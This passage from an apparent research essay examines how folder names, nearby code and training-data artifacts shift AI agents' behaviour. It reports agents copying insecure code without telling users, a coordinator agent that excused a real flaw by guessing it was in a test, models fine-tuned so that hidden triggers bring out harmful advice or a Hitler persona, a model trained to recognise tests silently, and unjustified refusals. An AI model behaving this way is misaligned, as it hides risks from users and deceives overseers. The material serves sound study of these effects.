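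This is one vendor's anecdote, not a controlled experiment. Contrast Security doesn't report how many runs it did before or after the renaming, and a model's behaviour can vary between runs with identical paths. The coordinator also cited the specification, which is a separate reason to leave the flaw alone. A written chain of reasoning may also leave out what determined the decision.

Contrast Security defends the coordinator, on the grounds that the name was legitimate evidence about the kind of task it had. But evidence that a flaw may be intentional isn't enough to justify leaving it in place. Let p be the probability that the flaw is intentional, C the cost of repairing an intentional flaw, and L the cost of leaving a real one. Leaving it is the better choice only if

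p × C > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + C)

If leaving a real flaw in place is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary repair, p has to exceed 98%. A folder name can hardly justify that much certainty, especially against three critical findings, and the coordinator could have asked a person. So if the coordinator was treating the name as evidence, it gave the name far too much weight. For its own experiments, the company now recommends names that don't reveal the purpose of a test.

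### OpenAI's rules for reading context

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks root rules above the system, developer and user roles, and guidelines below them. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should ignore an order in a file unless someone with authority has told it to follow such files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

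A folder name contains no instruction, so this ranking barely affects it. Names matter because, under another rule, the model should infer the intent behind an instruction from contextual cues, background knowledge and the user's history. For example, someone who pastes in only an error message probably wants an explanation. In this respect, OpenAI wants its models to treat their surroundings as evidence about the task.

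The same document limits how a model may act on its conclusions. The model shouldn't pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically imply. When a user's goals are unclear during agentic work, it should be cautious and minimize irreversible harm. The unrequested passwords are a borderline case under these rules, since they follow from the instructions only if the name `secure_create_user` counts as an instruction.

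Hints in the context can also override guidelines on tone and style, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only if someone explicitly asks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says these defaults shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". By this standard, a directory name could make a model's answers terser but shouldn't make them less truthful. The 2025 text also tells the model not to let lower-authority content confuse it into playing a different persona when it interprets higher-level principles.

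One of OpenAI's rules covers situations like the `vulnfactory` incident. Unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, the model should act as if its side effects will be real, even when it is probably in a simulation or a test. A suggestive path doesn't count as an explicit statement, so an agent following the rule could still suspect a test but couldn't use the suspicion as an excuse for carelessness. Contrast Security doesn't name the model behind its coordinator, so we don't know whether OpenAI's rules applied to it.

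The Model Spec is a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully meet. OpenAI's public tests cover text-only interactions, and it measures agentic behaviour internally, so outsiders can't use the public tests to check how models handle hints in a file system. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records a further revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the spec around five values, added guidance on context and memory, and changed the guidance on side effects.

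### How well agents read their surroundings

An agent that relies on its surroundings has to interpret them correctly. In *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this on personal files. They interviewed more than 100 people, combined files from selected participants into three fictional users (a student who makes online content, a legal executive and a financial analyst), and wrote 581 questions about more than 2,000 files. Some questions asked for a fact, and others for a profile of the user, such as the person's usual weekly health routine, which an agent has to piece together from calendars, running logs, photos and messages.

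The best system, ChatGPT's agent mode, answered 48.3% of the profiling questions correctly and 62.8% of the factual ones. An agent with GPT-5.2 and a terminal, which is closer to a coding agent, reached 30.0% and 48.2%. These systems date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only about 20 profiling questions per user, so small differences are unreliable.

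The files' organisation made a large difference. ChatGPT's agent mode answered 90.3% of the factual questions about the legal executive, whose files were formal and clearly structured, but only 31.2% of those about the student, whose files involved many people. In one case it found real health records but attributed the user's routine to the user's pet. The terminal agent invented a file called `Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt` and then reported that it couldn't open the file. Yang and colleagues also found that simpler systems, which retrieve passages and answer in a single pass, often relied too heavily on file names and directory strings instead of the files' contents.

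HippoCamp gave agents explicit questions about the user, so it doesn't measure what a model infers from a path while doing something else. But it shows that agents with full access to someone's files can still misjudge that person. If surroundings affect behaviour through such inferences, we should expect many of the effects to come from wrong ones.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the evidence account. Claude Opus 4.6 had to reconstruct readable code from JavaScript that was deliberately hard to read and came with false names for parts of the program. The false names survived in its code even when it demonstrably understood what the code did. Asking it to verify that each name matched the mathematics failed in all 12 cases. If the model used names as evidence of what a function does, it should have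 dropped the wrong ones once it understood the function.

A defender of this view could answer that the model treated the job as a faithful restoration, in which the original names should stay. Asking it to write the program from scratch reduced the survival of false names from 100% to 20% for a physics program and to zero for a pathfinding program, which supports this answer. But faithful restoration doesn't explain why the model kept the false names after an explicit request to check them, so at least some of the effect looks more like copying than judgement.

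### Would a selected character have done the same?

Most of these results would look the same if the names had led the model to adopt a character. A security-minded engineer would add passwords and check inputs everywhere, so the `secure_` runs fit both accounts. Using fresh agents doesn't distinguish them, because each agent could have taken on the character again from the code. The flat complexity scores fit a change in the perceived task slightly better than a change from a careful to a careless programmer, but the measure is crude.

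The coordinator's reasoning about `vulnfactory` reads like an inference about the task, although a model playing a vulnerability researcher could have written the same words. It may matter more that the reviewers flagged the flaw and only the coordinator excused it. If they all saw the path, the name changed only the coordinator's decision, which was the one that depended on the author's intentions. A general change of character should have affected the reviewers too.

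The prefixes `lazy_` and `unsafe_` could separate the accounts better, because both words have technical meanings. A lazy function delays its work until something needs the result, and `unsafe` can mark code that bypasses a language's usual checks. An agent that reads the prefixes as evidence would likely write deferred computations and handle risky operations with extra care, while one that has taken on a lazy or reckless character would likely write sloppy code. `energetic_` is harder to explain as evidence about the task, since no obvious kind of project calls for energetic functions, though an agent might read the word as a request for speed.

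The accounts also differ about what should happen when the prompt makes the code's purpose explicit. If `vulnfactory` is only evidence, its effect should disappear once someone says in the prompt that the code is going into production, because the model no longer has to infer the purpose from the name. If the name has selected a character, some of the effect should remain.

Unrelated questions are not a decisive test of the evidence account. An inference about a coding job shouldn't change a model's answer about what it would do as ruler of the world, and Llama's answers to that question did change after it was given facts about Hitler's life. But the model may have inferred that its task was to play Hitler. In that case the usual assistant was still doing what it inferred the user wanted, so the evidence account can explain even a complete change of voice.

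## The view that surroundings trigger copied or trained habits

The third account holds that surroundings trigger copied or trained habits, without the model having to infer anything about the speaker or the task. Copying comes from next-word prediction, which teaches a model to continue the patterns in its context. After reading three functions without error handling, it may write a fourth that also lacks it. Trained habits come from post-training, which attaches responses to whatever features the training examples happened to share. If many examples paired a certain folder name with one-line answers, the name alone may later produce a one-line answer.

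The main attraction of this account is that it requires few assumptions. Training certainly produces copying and habits, whereas an inferred character is a hypothesis. The account also covers results that would be odd if the model were inferring a character, such as the false names that Claude Opus 4.6 kept in its code even after Guzmán Lorenzo asked it to check them. It also makes its own predictions, starting with copied behaviour closely resembling the material in the context. Habits should sometimes appear regardless of what a cue means, and they should be missing from models trained on different data.

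### Buggy code in the prompt

The early evidence comes from code completion. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote Python (not the company's later coding agent of the same name), on 158 short programming problems. Each prompt began with three solved examples from other problems, either all correct or all containing subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding a comment that told it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

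The researchers concluded that Codex was better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help. They thought it unlikely that unfamiliar input had confused it, because the public code it had trained on was full of similar mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) offers a reason for the growing gap. Buggy code in the training text tends to precede more buggy code, so better prediction strengthens the tendency to add bugs, even though larger models still wrote more correct code overall.

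The first account explains this result almost as well. Since the examples solved other problems, Codex couldn't reproduce their faulty lines, and it seems to have picked up a general tendency to write faulty code. We could describe this as abstract copying or as inferring that the programmer is careless. After all, buggy code predicts more buggy code largely because the same people write both. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the flaws in the output match those in the context.

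*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger effect when the bug is inside the function that the model has to finish. Models passed the tests 41.1–54.9% of the time when given a sound beginning, 3.9–9.3% with no beginning, and only 0.5–3.1% with a beginning that contained a potential bug. But the bug also made the task harder, because a correct ending had to work around it. The models' most common endings were often the same with or without the bug, so the models may have overlooked it and followed a trained habit rather than copied it.

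### An author's name in a Copilot prompt

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a bare name. The researchers gave GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, a Python file with an unfinished function for removing an email address from a database. They checked its suggestions for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. With the control file, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers named the file's author as Andrey Petrov, who leads a very popular Python library, 4 of 25 were vulnerable. When they named Hammond Pearce, the study's lead author, 11 of 24 were.

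We would expect this pattern if the name selected a character. The researchers had guessed that Petrov's name would bring out better code. But the numbers are too small to confirm the pattern. If the suggestions were independent, a gap as large as the one between Pearce's name and the control would arise by chance about 14% of the time.

The control's vulnerability score was probably also low by chance. The researchers made 14 small changes, including the two names, that did not add a second database function, and 11 of them raised the number of vulnerable suggestions. One of the 11 only replaced the word "remove" with "delete" in a comment. Across all 14, 129 of 346 suggestions (37%) were vulnerable. The comment "fixed sql injection vulnerability" should have helped if Copilot had used it as evidence about the task, but 12 of the 25 suggestions made with it were vulnerable.

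In this test, neighbouring code that showed the behaviour had a far stronger effect than a name that only hinted at it. None of 18 suggestions were vulnerable when the database function above the unfinished one was secure, compared with 17 of 18 when it was vulnerable. However, Copilot was a weak model by current standards, and it completed code rather than working through a task as an agent.

### Flaws that spread through a repository

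Current agents behave in a similar way, even though they choose for themselves what to read. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, built versions of the same repository that differed only in the security of code related to the task. They measured how often an agent's code was both working and secure, and compared the two settings:

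context-security gap = secure share in secure surroundings − secure share in insecure surroundings

Their more realistic test used 20 pairs of tasks from five open-source C and C++ projects. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory-safety bug and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Similar code elsewhere contained the relevant safety check in one version of the repository but not in the other. The researchers then built the project and ran it on an input known to trigger the bug. Each agent attempted each task five times, so each percentage is based on 100 attempts.

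All five models wrote less secure code in the insecure version, with an average gap of 35.4 percentage points. The models were GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, falling from 91% to 42%.

The other test gave the researchers more control. Three of the models had to write a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. The new application didn't depend on the others. Compared with an empty workspace, insecure neighbours lowered the secure share by 3.4 points on average and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points. The gap was smaller than in the first test, probably because an agent could do this job without using the neighbours.

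In one variation, Sun and colleagues gave some agents neighbours whose flaws were of kinds that the new application's security tests didn't cover. If flawed surroundings made the agent act like a careless programmer, or led it to infer that nobody on the project cared about security, we would expect other kinds of flaws to become more common. But security changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style. When the researchers made the neighbours insecure in only one way, most of the new flaws were of that kind. This is good evidence for copying, although neighbours with relevant flaws had an effect of only a few points, and a smaller general effect could have gone unnoticed.

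This narrow pattern differs from the Codex result, where bugs in some problems led to worse answers to others. Codex had not been post-trained as an assistant, which may have left it more inclined to imitate bad programmers in general, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

The agents could often recognise the flaws in their own code. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable C and C++ solutions from three of the models and continued each conversation in two separate branches. When asked in one branch whether the new code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked in the other why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere that had a similar weakness. These explanations came after the fact and may not describe what caused the behaviour.

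A defender of the evidence account could say that the agents had inferred how the project's owners wanted the code written. Following conventions is often part of the job. But an assistant that knowingly follows a dangerous convention should mention it. The two Claude models mentioned the possible flaw in their closing messages for 5.9% and 11.8% of their vulnerable solutions, and the other three models never did.

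Instructions changed the amount of copying without stopping it. In the C and C++ tasks, telling agents to follow the repository's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in existing bugs, or a general reminder about security, left a gap of 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning reduced both the benefit of secure neighbours and the harm from insecure ones, compared with the style instruction. So the warning seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than helping them reject the bad parts.

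Sun and colleagues varied the contents of files, not file or folder names. Models can also copy names, as happened with function-name prefixes in Eicher and Irgolic's experiment, but copying a name is very different from adopting a new manner or set of values.

### Habits from batches of training data

When a model's behaviour changes but nothing in the context displays the new behaviour, the model has nothing to copy. A trained habit can still explain the change, because the link between cue and response is in the network's weights.

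Some habits may come from exposure to examples in training. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared how readily code models produce known bugs and the corrected versions of the same code. The models produced the bugs more readily, especially when their training data had contained only the buggy version. They still did so when the data included the fixes, so exposure explains only part of the preference. The test cases may also over-represent bugs that models are prone to write.

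*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's habits can become tied to accidental features of its training data. Developers assemble post-training data from many separate batches, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each batch also has features that weren't chosen for this purpose, such as its vocabulary, its formatting or the way its questions begin. If these features are rare in the other batches, they predict the behaviour, and the model may learn to rely on them.

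Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is an example outsiders can check, because Ai2 published the training data. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in that data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to a formally worded question about language by writing a program.

Murray and colleagues built two tools to study such habits. SURF looks for them and needs only the ability to send a model prompts. It begins with a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request, and a large list of features that prompts can have. In each round it picks up to five features at a time and has a language model write a prompt that combines them, typically producing 360 prompts. The model under test answers, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF saves the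 highest-scoring prompts and uses them to decide which features to pick next:

weight of a feature = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that contain it

Features that recur in failures therefore become more common in later rounds. The researchers usually ran about 15 searches in parallel because each tended to converge on different features.

TURF traces a failure back to the training data, so it needs access to that data. A language model first lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response, and TURF groups similar prompt features. Given a bad answer, TURF identifies the features that make it bad and finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data. It then counts how often each prompt feature accompanied them. Of the failing prompt's features, the one with the highest count is the suspected trigger. For the unwanted programs, that was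 highly formal vocabulary, with a count of 831 out of 1,000.

SURF found misplaced behaviour in every model the researchers tested. For four of the six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 prompts from SURF's search for refusals led to unjustified refusals. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 1% did. SURF searches for failures, so these aren't error rates for normal use. But most types of failure persisted when the researchers rephrased the best prompts in 20 ways each, still occurring in tens of percent of the answers.

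A count of shared features shows only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained models on altered data. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to reject questions with a false premise, such as the question of when James Watt invented the airplane. It also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because the question had the same form. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirmed true inventions, made this mistake less often.

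Notation can trigger a trained habit, and the result resembles effects that people might put down to a change of character. One batch of maths problems in Ai2's training data often used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the answers often called a Python maths library that Tülu 3 couldn't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 called the library 50% more often, made up the library's output and got more answers wrong. The habit survived later reinforcement learning on maths.

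The researchers also rewrote logic questions in the style of a batch of data-extraction tasks, with headings such as "Context:". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had different training data, barely changed. If the format had conveyed something about the task or the speaker, we would expect Qwen2 to react too, so Tülu 3's short answers probably reflect a habit from its training rather than a hasty persona. Comparing models would be just as useful for directory names, because a word like `scratch` has much the same meaning for every model, while the accidents of post-training differ.

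Another trained habit appeared in Tülu 3, an Ai2 model that sometimes claimed Ai2 had made other companies' models as well. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples taught it who had made it, so a small batch can evidently have a wide effect if it is almost the only data on a subject.

Murray and colleagues studied single questions and answers, not agents with files and tools, but their explanation could easily extend to paths. If a developer generated a batch of agent tasks in containers that shared a working directory, the path would predict the batch's behaviour as well as LaTeX did. Outsiders can't check this for models whose training data is secret.

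### Conditional misalignment

The habits discussed so far have been narrow, such as writing code or denying a fact. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that an incidental cue can also bring out broad misconduct. They built on an earlier finding, called emergent misalignment, that fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it give harmful advice or praise Nazis when asked about unrelated subjects. Developers can reduce this by mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, or adding a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether these remedies remove the problem or only hide it.

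In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model was then asked general questions in two versions, with 100 answers to each. None of the answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip. For a question about making quick money, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 4.3% when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

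Another experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that asked the model to write its answer as a Python string in a template. This format resembled the coding data but was unrelated to the questions. The table gives the main results.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | A fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
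| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Python-string template | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Python-string template | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Python-string template | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Raising the share of insecure code in the training mixture made little difference to GPT-4o. With 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the template, only slightly more often than with 20% insecure code, and still less than 0.4% of the time without the template. Training on 10,000 benign examples afterwards reduced the rate under the template to less than 0.5%, though this was still about ten times the rate with a plain prompt.

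Inoculation prompting is a remedy that changes the training prompts so that they ask for the bad behaviour. The model can then learn to produce that behaviour on request and is less likely to become bad in general. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with a distinctive formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model later called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when the formatting appeared. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when they put the same sentence in the system prompt during testing, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

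Other sentences with different meanings had a similar effect. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. In another test, the researchers inoculated a model against insecure code by telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it a maximally truth-seeking AI, although the same prompt had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1. The choice of inoculation prompt matters, since with a different one in the Hitler test, only sentences that closely resembled it still triggered the persona.

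The side effect was smaller when the training resembled the methods that companies use. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they repeated that prompt after training, 21.6% of answers to the general questions were misaligned if the training answers had come from another model, compared with 11.6% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced the side effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic has reported that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75–90% in its own reinforcement learning, but it measured that reduction without the inoculation prompt.

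### Conditional personas

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn conditional behaviours, or "conditional personas", alongside their general ones. This reading makes it hard to distinguish a trained habit from a selected character. The link between the Python template and misconduct looks like a habit, because it comes from fine-tuning and a template gives an honest assistant no reason to change its values. But the template brings out harmful advice, deception and extreme opinions on subjects that the training data never covered, rather than a fixed response, and a persona is supposed to explain this kind of consistency across subjects. Supporters of the persona selection model could say that fine-tuning created a second version of the assistant and trained the network to predict it in certain contexts.

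The triggers also work in different ways. Some seem to work through shared words rather than meaning, since an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character should make the Hitler persona less likely if the model followed its meaning. The fish recipes suggest that other triggers do work through meaning. A question about the maritime industry needn't share any wording with a recipe for poisoned cod, so the model must have generalised from fish to the sea, which an account based only on surface features would not predict.

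Bad examples also seem to have different effects in the context than in the training data. Insecure code in a repository led Sun and colleagues' agents to repeat mostly the same kinds of flaws, while insecure code in fine-tuning data changed what GPT-4o said about unrelated matters. Sun and colleagues didn't ask their agents any unrelated questions, so we don't know whether the agents' values changed too.

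Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned these models on a small scale, with deliberately harmful data, to show the effect. GPT-4o without that fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the Python template, so the percentages don't measure how often a cue makes an ordinary assistant misbehave. The researchers argue that real training data can accidentally include harmful examples among many more good ones, and they cite a less artificial case in which safety training removed misalignment from chats but not from agent tasks. A folder name that appeared with such examples could become a trigger in the same way, and a developer who didn't know about the link would have little reason to test that name.

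## How to test whether names and files change the persona

The three accounts often predict the same behaviour, so a useful experiment has to include tasks where their predictions differ. Suppose we compare an agent in a folder called `ctf-2026` with the same agent in a folder called `work`. The table shows how the first agent should differ from the second under each account.

| Probe | The name selects a character | The name is evidence about the task | The name triggers a habit |
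|---|---|---|---|
| A related task, such as writing code to break into a test server | More willing, in the manner of a hacker | More willing, because the code seems legitimate | More of whatever the nearby files contain or training attached to the name |
| An unrelated task, such as summarising a lease | The character's manner or values appear here too | Little or no change | No change, unless the trained response is a general one |
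| A question about identity or values | The answer may move towards the character | The usual answer | The usual answer, unless training attached another one to the name |
| The related task, after a statement that the name is arbitrary | The effect shrinks, but may last if the model has already written in character | The effect disappears | Most of the effect remains |

No single row is decisive. The last row separates habits from the other two accounts better than it separates those two from each other. A name picked at random is no evidence about the speaker either, so a model that weighed evidence perfectly would also drop the character. Stating the code's real purpose in the prompt, as suggested earlier, is a better way to tell character from task.

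Results in the second and third rows can also be misleading, because role-play and conditional misalignment both produce broad changes. Testing several models with different training data helps identify the effects of training.

### A paired experiment

The basic design changes the cue and nothing else. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, applies this idea to coding agents, using changes such as new variable names that leave a program's behaviour intact. Folder names suit the design well, since most code runs the same whatever its folder is called. The experiment could go as follows:

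1. Before the first run, write down the cue, the main outcome, the number of runs and the statistical test, and register this plan publicly.
2. Build two copies of a project that differ only in the cue. Compare the raw requests to the model to check that the harness hasn't added other differences.
3. Add a neutral name such as `work`, a nonsense name such as `vorlup`, and an ordinary name that takes up as many tokens as the cue.
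4. Start every run in a fresh session with stored memory switched off. Mix the order of the conditions, so that an unannounced change to the model affects all of them.
5. Repeat each condition many times, and ask the unrelated questions in separate branches of the conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.
6. Hide the condition from whoever scores the results.
7. Adjust the statistical test for the number of cues and outcomes.

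The extra names in step 3 rule out less interesting explanations. If `vorlup` has the same effect as `ctf-2026`, the model is probably reacting to an odd name rather than to hacking. If the ordinary name of equal length has the effect, the cause may be a small change in text length. A synonym such as `hacking-contest` is also worth adding, because the effect should carry over to it if the model is inferring something from the name's meaning, but not if the effect is a habit tied to the exact string.

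Step 6 takes more work than it seems to because agents copy names into their code and closing messages. Someone has to replace these names with a common placeholder before scoring. This is especially important when the scorer is another language model, since a suggestive name could influence the scorer in the same way it might influence the agent.

Registration protects against what *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) calls circular analysis. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied which features of a situation lead models to do things that people would disapprove of. At first they typically saw no such behaviour, so they modified the scenarios until it appeared. Suppose a researcher does this with a scenario in which the model is under threat, and then removes the threat. The rate of the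 behaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher kept a version whose rate happened to be high when the threat was present. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their modifications on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

If someone tries thirty folder names and reports only the one that worked, the apparent effect may be due to chance. An automated search such as SURF can suggest names worth testing, but confirming their effect requires new runs.

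### How many runs it takes

Suppose that an agent skips a security check in 5% of runs under the neutral name, and we want to be able to detect a rise to 15%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two rates and p̄ their average. The usual approximation for the number of runs per condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means that a name with no effect will produce a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With our rates,

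n = (1.96 × 0.424 + 0.84 × 0.418)² / 0.01 ≈ 140

We would then expect about 7 skipped checks in the neutral folder and 21 in the other. If the neutral folder produces exactly 7, the difference is significant only if the other folder produces at least 17. Fisher's exact test, a stricter method often used for small counts, requires about 160 runs per condition. Testing the cue and the three control names with 140 runs each takes 560 runs.

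Testing more names requires more runs per condition. If we test ten names that have no effect, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by ten, and each condition then needs about 240 runs.

Detecting a small effect takes far more runs, about 2,200 per condition for a rise from 5% to 7%. If bare names mostly cause small shifts between versions of the assistant, an experiment with 140 runs will usually miss them, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence that there is none.

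The figure of 140 runs also applies to only one task. Ten runs on each of 14 tasks would give a more general answer, but the name may matter for some tasks and not others, so the analysis has to allow for variation between tasks instead of treating all 140 runs as interchangeable.

The size of an effect is easier to compare across tasks as an odds ratio than as a difference in percentage points. A rise from 5% to 15% multiplies the odds by 3.4, while a rise from 45% to 55% multiplies them by only 1.5. Järviniemi and colleagues use odds ratios for this reason, and they estimate many of them at once. In each run they set 12 features of the situation independently at random and then fitted

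log odds of the behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

where b is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. Every run thus adds information about all 12 features. The formula assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale, like independent cues in the earlier odds calculation, so it could miss names that matter only in combination.

Their experiment covered 23 models and 11 scenarios, with 628,653 samples. The largest effects came from explicit statements, such as goals, conflicts between the model's goals and people's, and instructions about how to behave. Three of the features were closer to implicit context. The calendar date had no consistent effect. The name of the tag for the model's reasoning had very small effects, although `SCRATCHPAD_REASONING`, which is common in published safety tests, slightly changed the behaviour of the most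 capable group of models. Irrelevant filler made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and made almost no difference to Google's. The experiment didn't test folder names, but these results suggest that we should plan for small effects that differ between developers.

### Choosing what to measure

The best main outcome to measure is usually what the agent builds or does. This is what people care about, and it can often be scored without judgement, for example by checking whether the code hashes a password. But an action rarely reveals its cause, so the protocol also needs the other probes.

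Questionnaires are easy to run and can cover values that never come up in a coding job. But they measure how a model describes itself, which may not match how it acts, as the *Personascope* results suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report that accompanied the model's release, scores how well a model's self-descriptions agree with its behaviour, averaged over about 3,200 automated investigations per model. Opus 5's self-descriptions matched its behaviour better than those of the three earlier models in the comparison. Anthropic was testing the normal assistant, but researchers could compute the same score separately for each folder name.

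A language model can judge thousands of transcripts for qualities such as recklessness, which no simple test can detect, but people need to check its verdicts. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reviewed some of the transcripts that a model had flagged as sabotage of safety research, and all were false alarms. Järviniemi and colleagues gave their judge models a description of the exact behaviour to look for, such as suppressing a particular message, and revised the description until errors were rare. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with human labels on 65 transcripts. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the human labels more closely than one that scored every quality at once.

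The network's internal activity would be the most direct measure of a persona and might reveal a change that the model never expresses, but researchers can't yet rely on it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that read this activity can detect a related hidden state, a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. They needed a model whose state they knew, so they first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to say nothing about the test in its reasoning.

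The researchers then tried to predict the § sign from the network's activity before the sign appeared. They used three kinds of method, and none was reliable. Linear probes compute a weighted sum of the activity. The Jacobian Lens translates the activity into words that it makes more likely. Activation Oracles are copies of a model trained to answer questions about another network's activity. The researchers built all of them on the original Qwen model, so the methods had no information about what § meant.

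Even the sign was of little use for agent work. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam, but in at most 0.2% of runs on two sets of agent tasks. When the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the rates on the agent tasks rose only to 6.3% and 0.4%. We would need a better check than this before we could trust a method that reads an agent's persona from its internal activity to measure how folder names affect that persona.

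### What a reasoning trace can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an agent writes in its reasoning that it left a flaw alone because of the folder's name, that is good evidence that the name mattered, but we learn very little if it never mentions the name.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model cites the name in 30% of the runs where the name influences it and in 1% of the runs where it doesn't. If the probability of influence starts at 50%, a citation raises it to 97%, because a citation is 30 times as likely when the name influences the model (0.30 / 0.01). If the model doesn't cite the name, the probability falls only to 41%, because a missing citation is still about 0.7 times as likely when the name influences the model (0.70 / 0.99).

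Experiments with hints support the claim that a model's silence about a cue is weak evidence that the cue had no effect. Researchers add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question and look at the cases where the model gives the hinted answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from 12 open-weight models, using six types of hint, including metadata. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone who reads only an agent's closing message could therefore miss a cue that appears in its reasoning.

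The reasoning can omit the hint too, and the measured rate of omission depends on the classifier. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic classifiers to the same reasoning traces. One rated 69.7% of them as faithful to the hint's influence and the other 82.6%. The gap was largest for hints that appealed to the user's opinion or to consistency. A study of folder names that reports how often agents acknowledge the name should therefore have people check a sample.

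Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that it influenced the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only in a final check, after reaching its answer by other means. A search for the hint's words would count this as influence. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. With folder names, this could happen if an agent inferred from `scratch` that the code was temporary and wrote down that conclusion without mentioning the folder.

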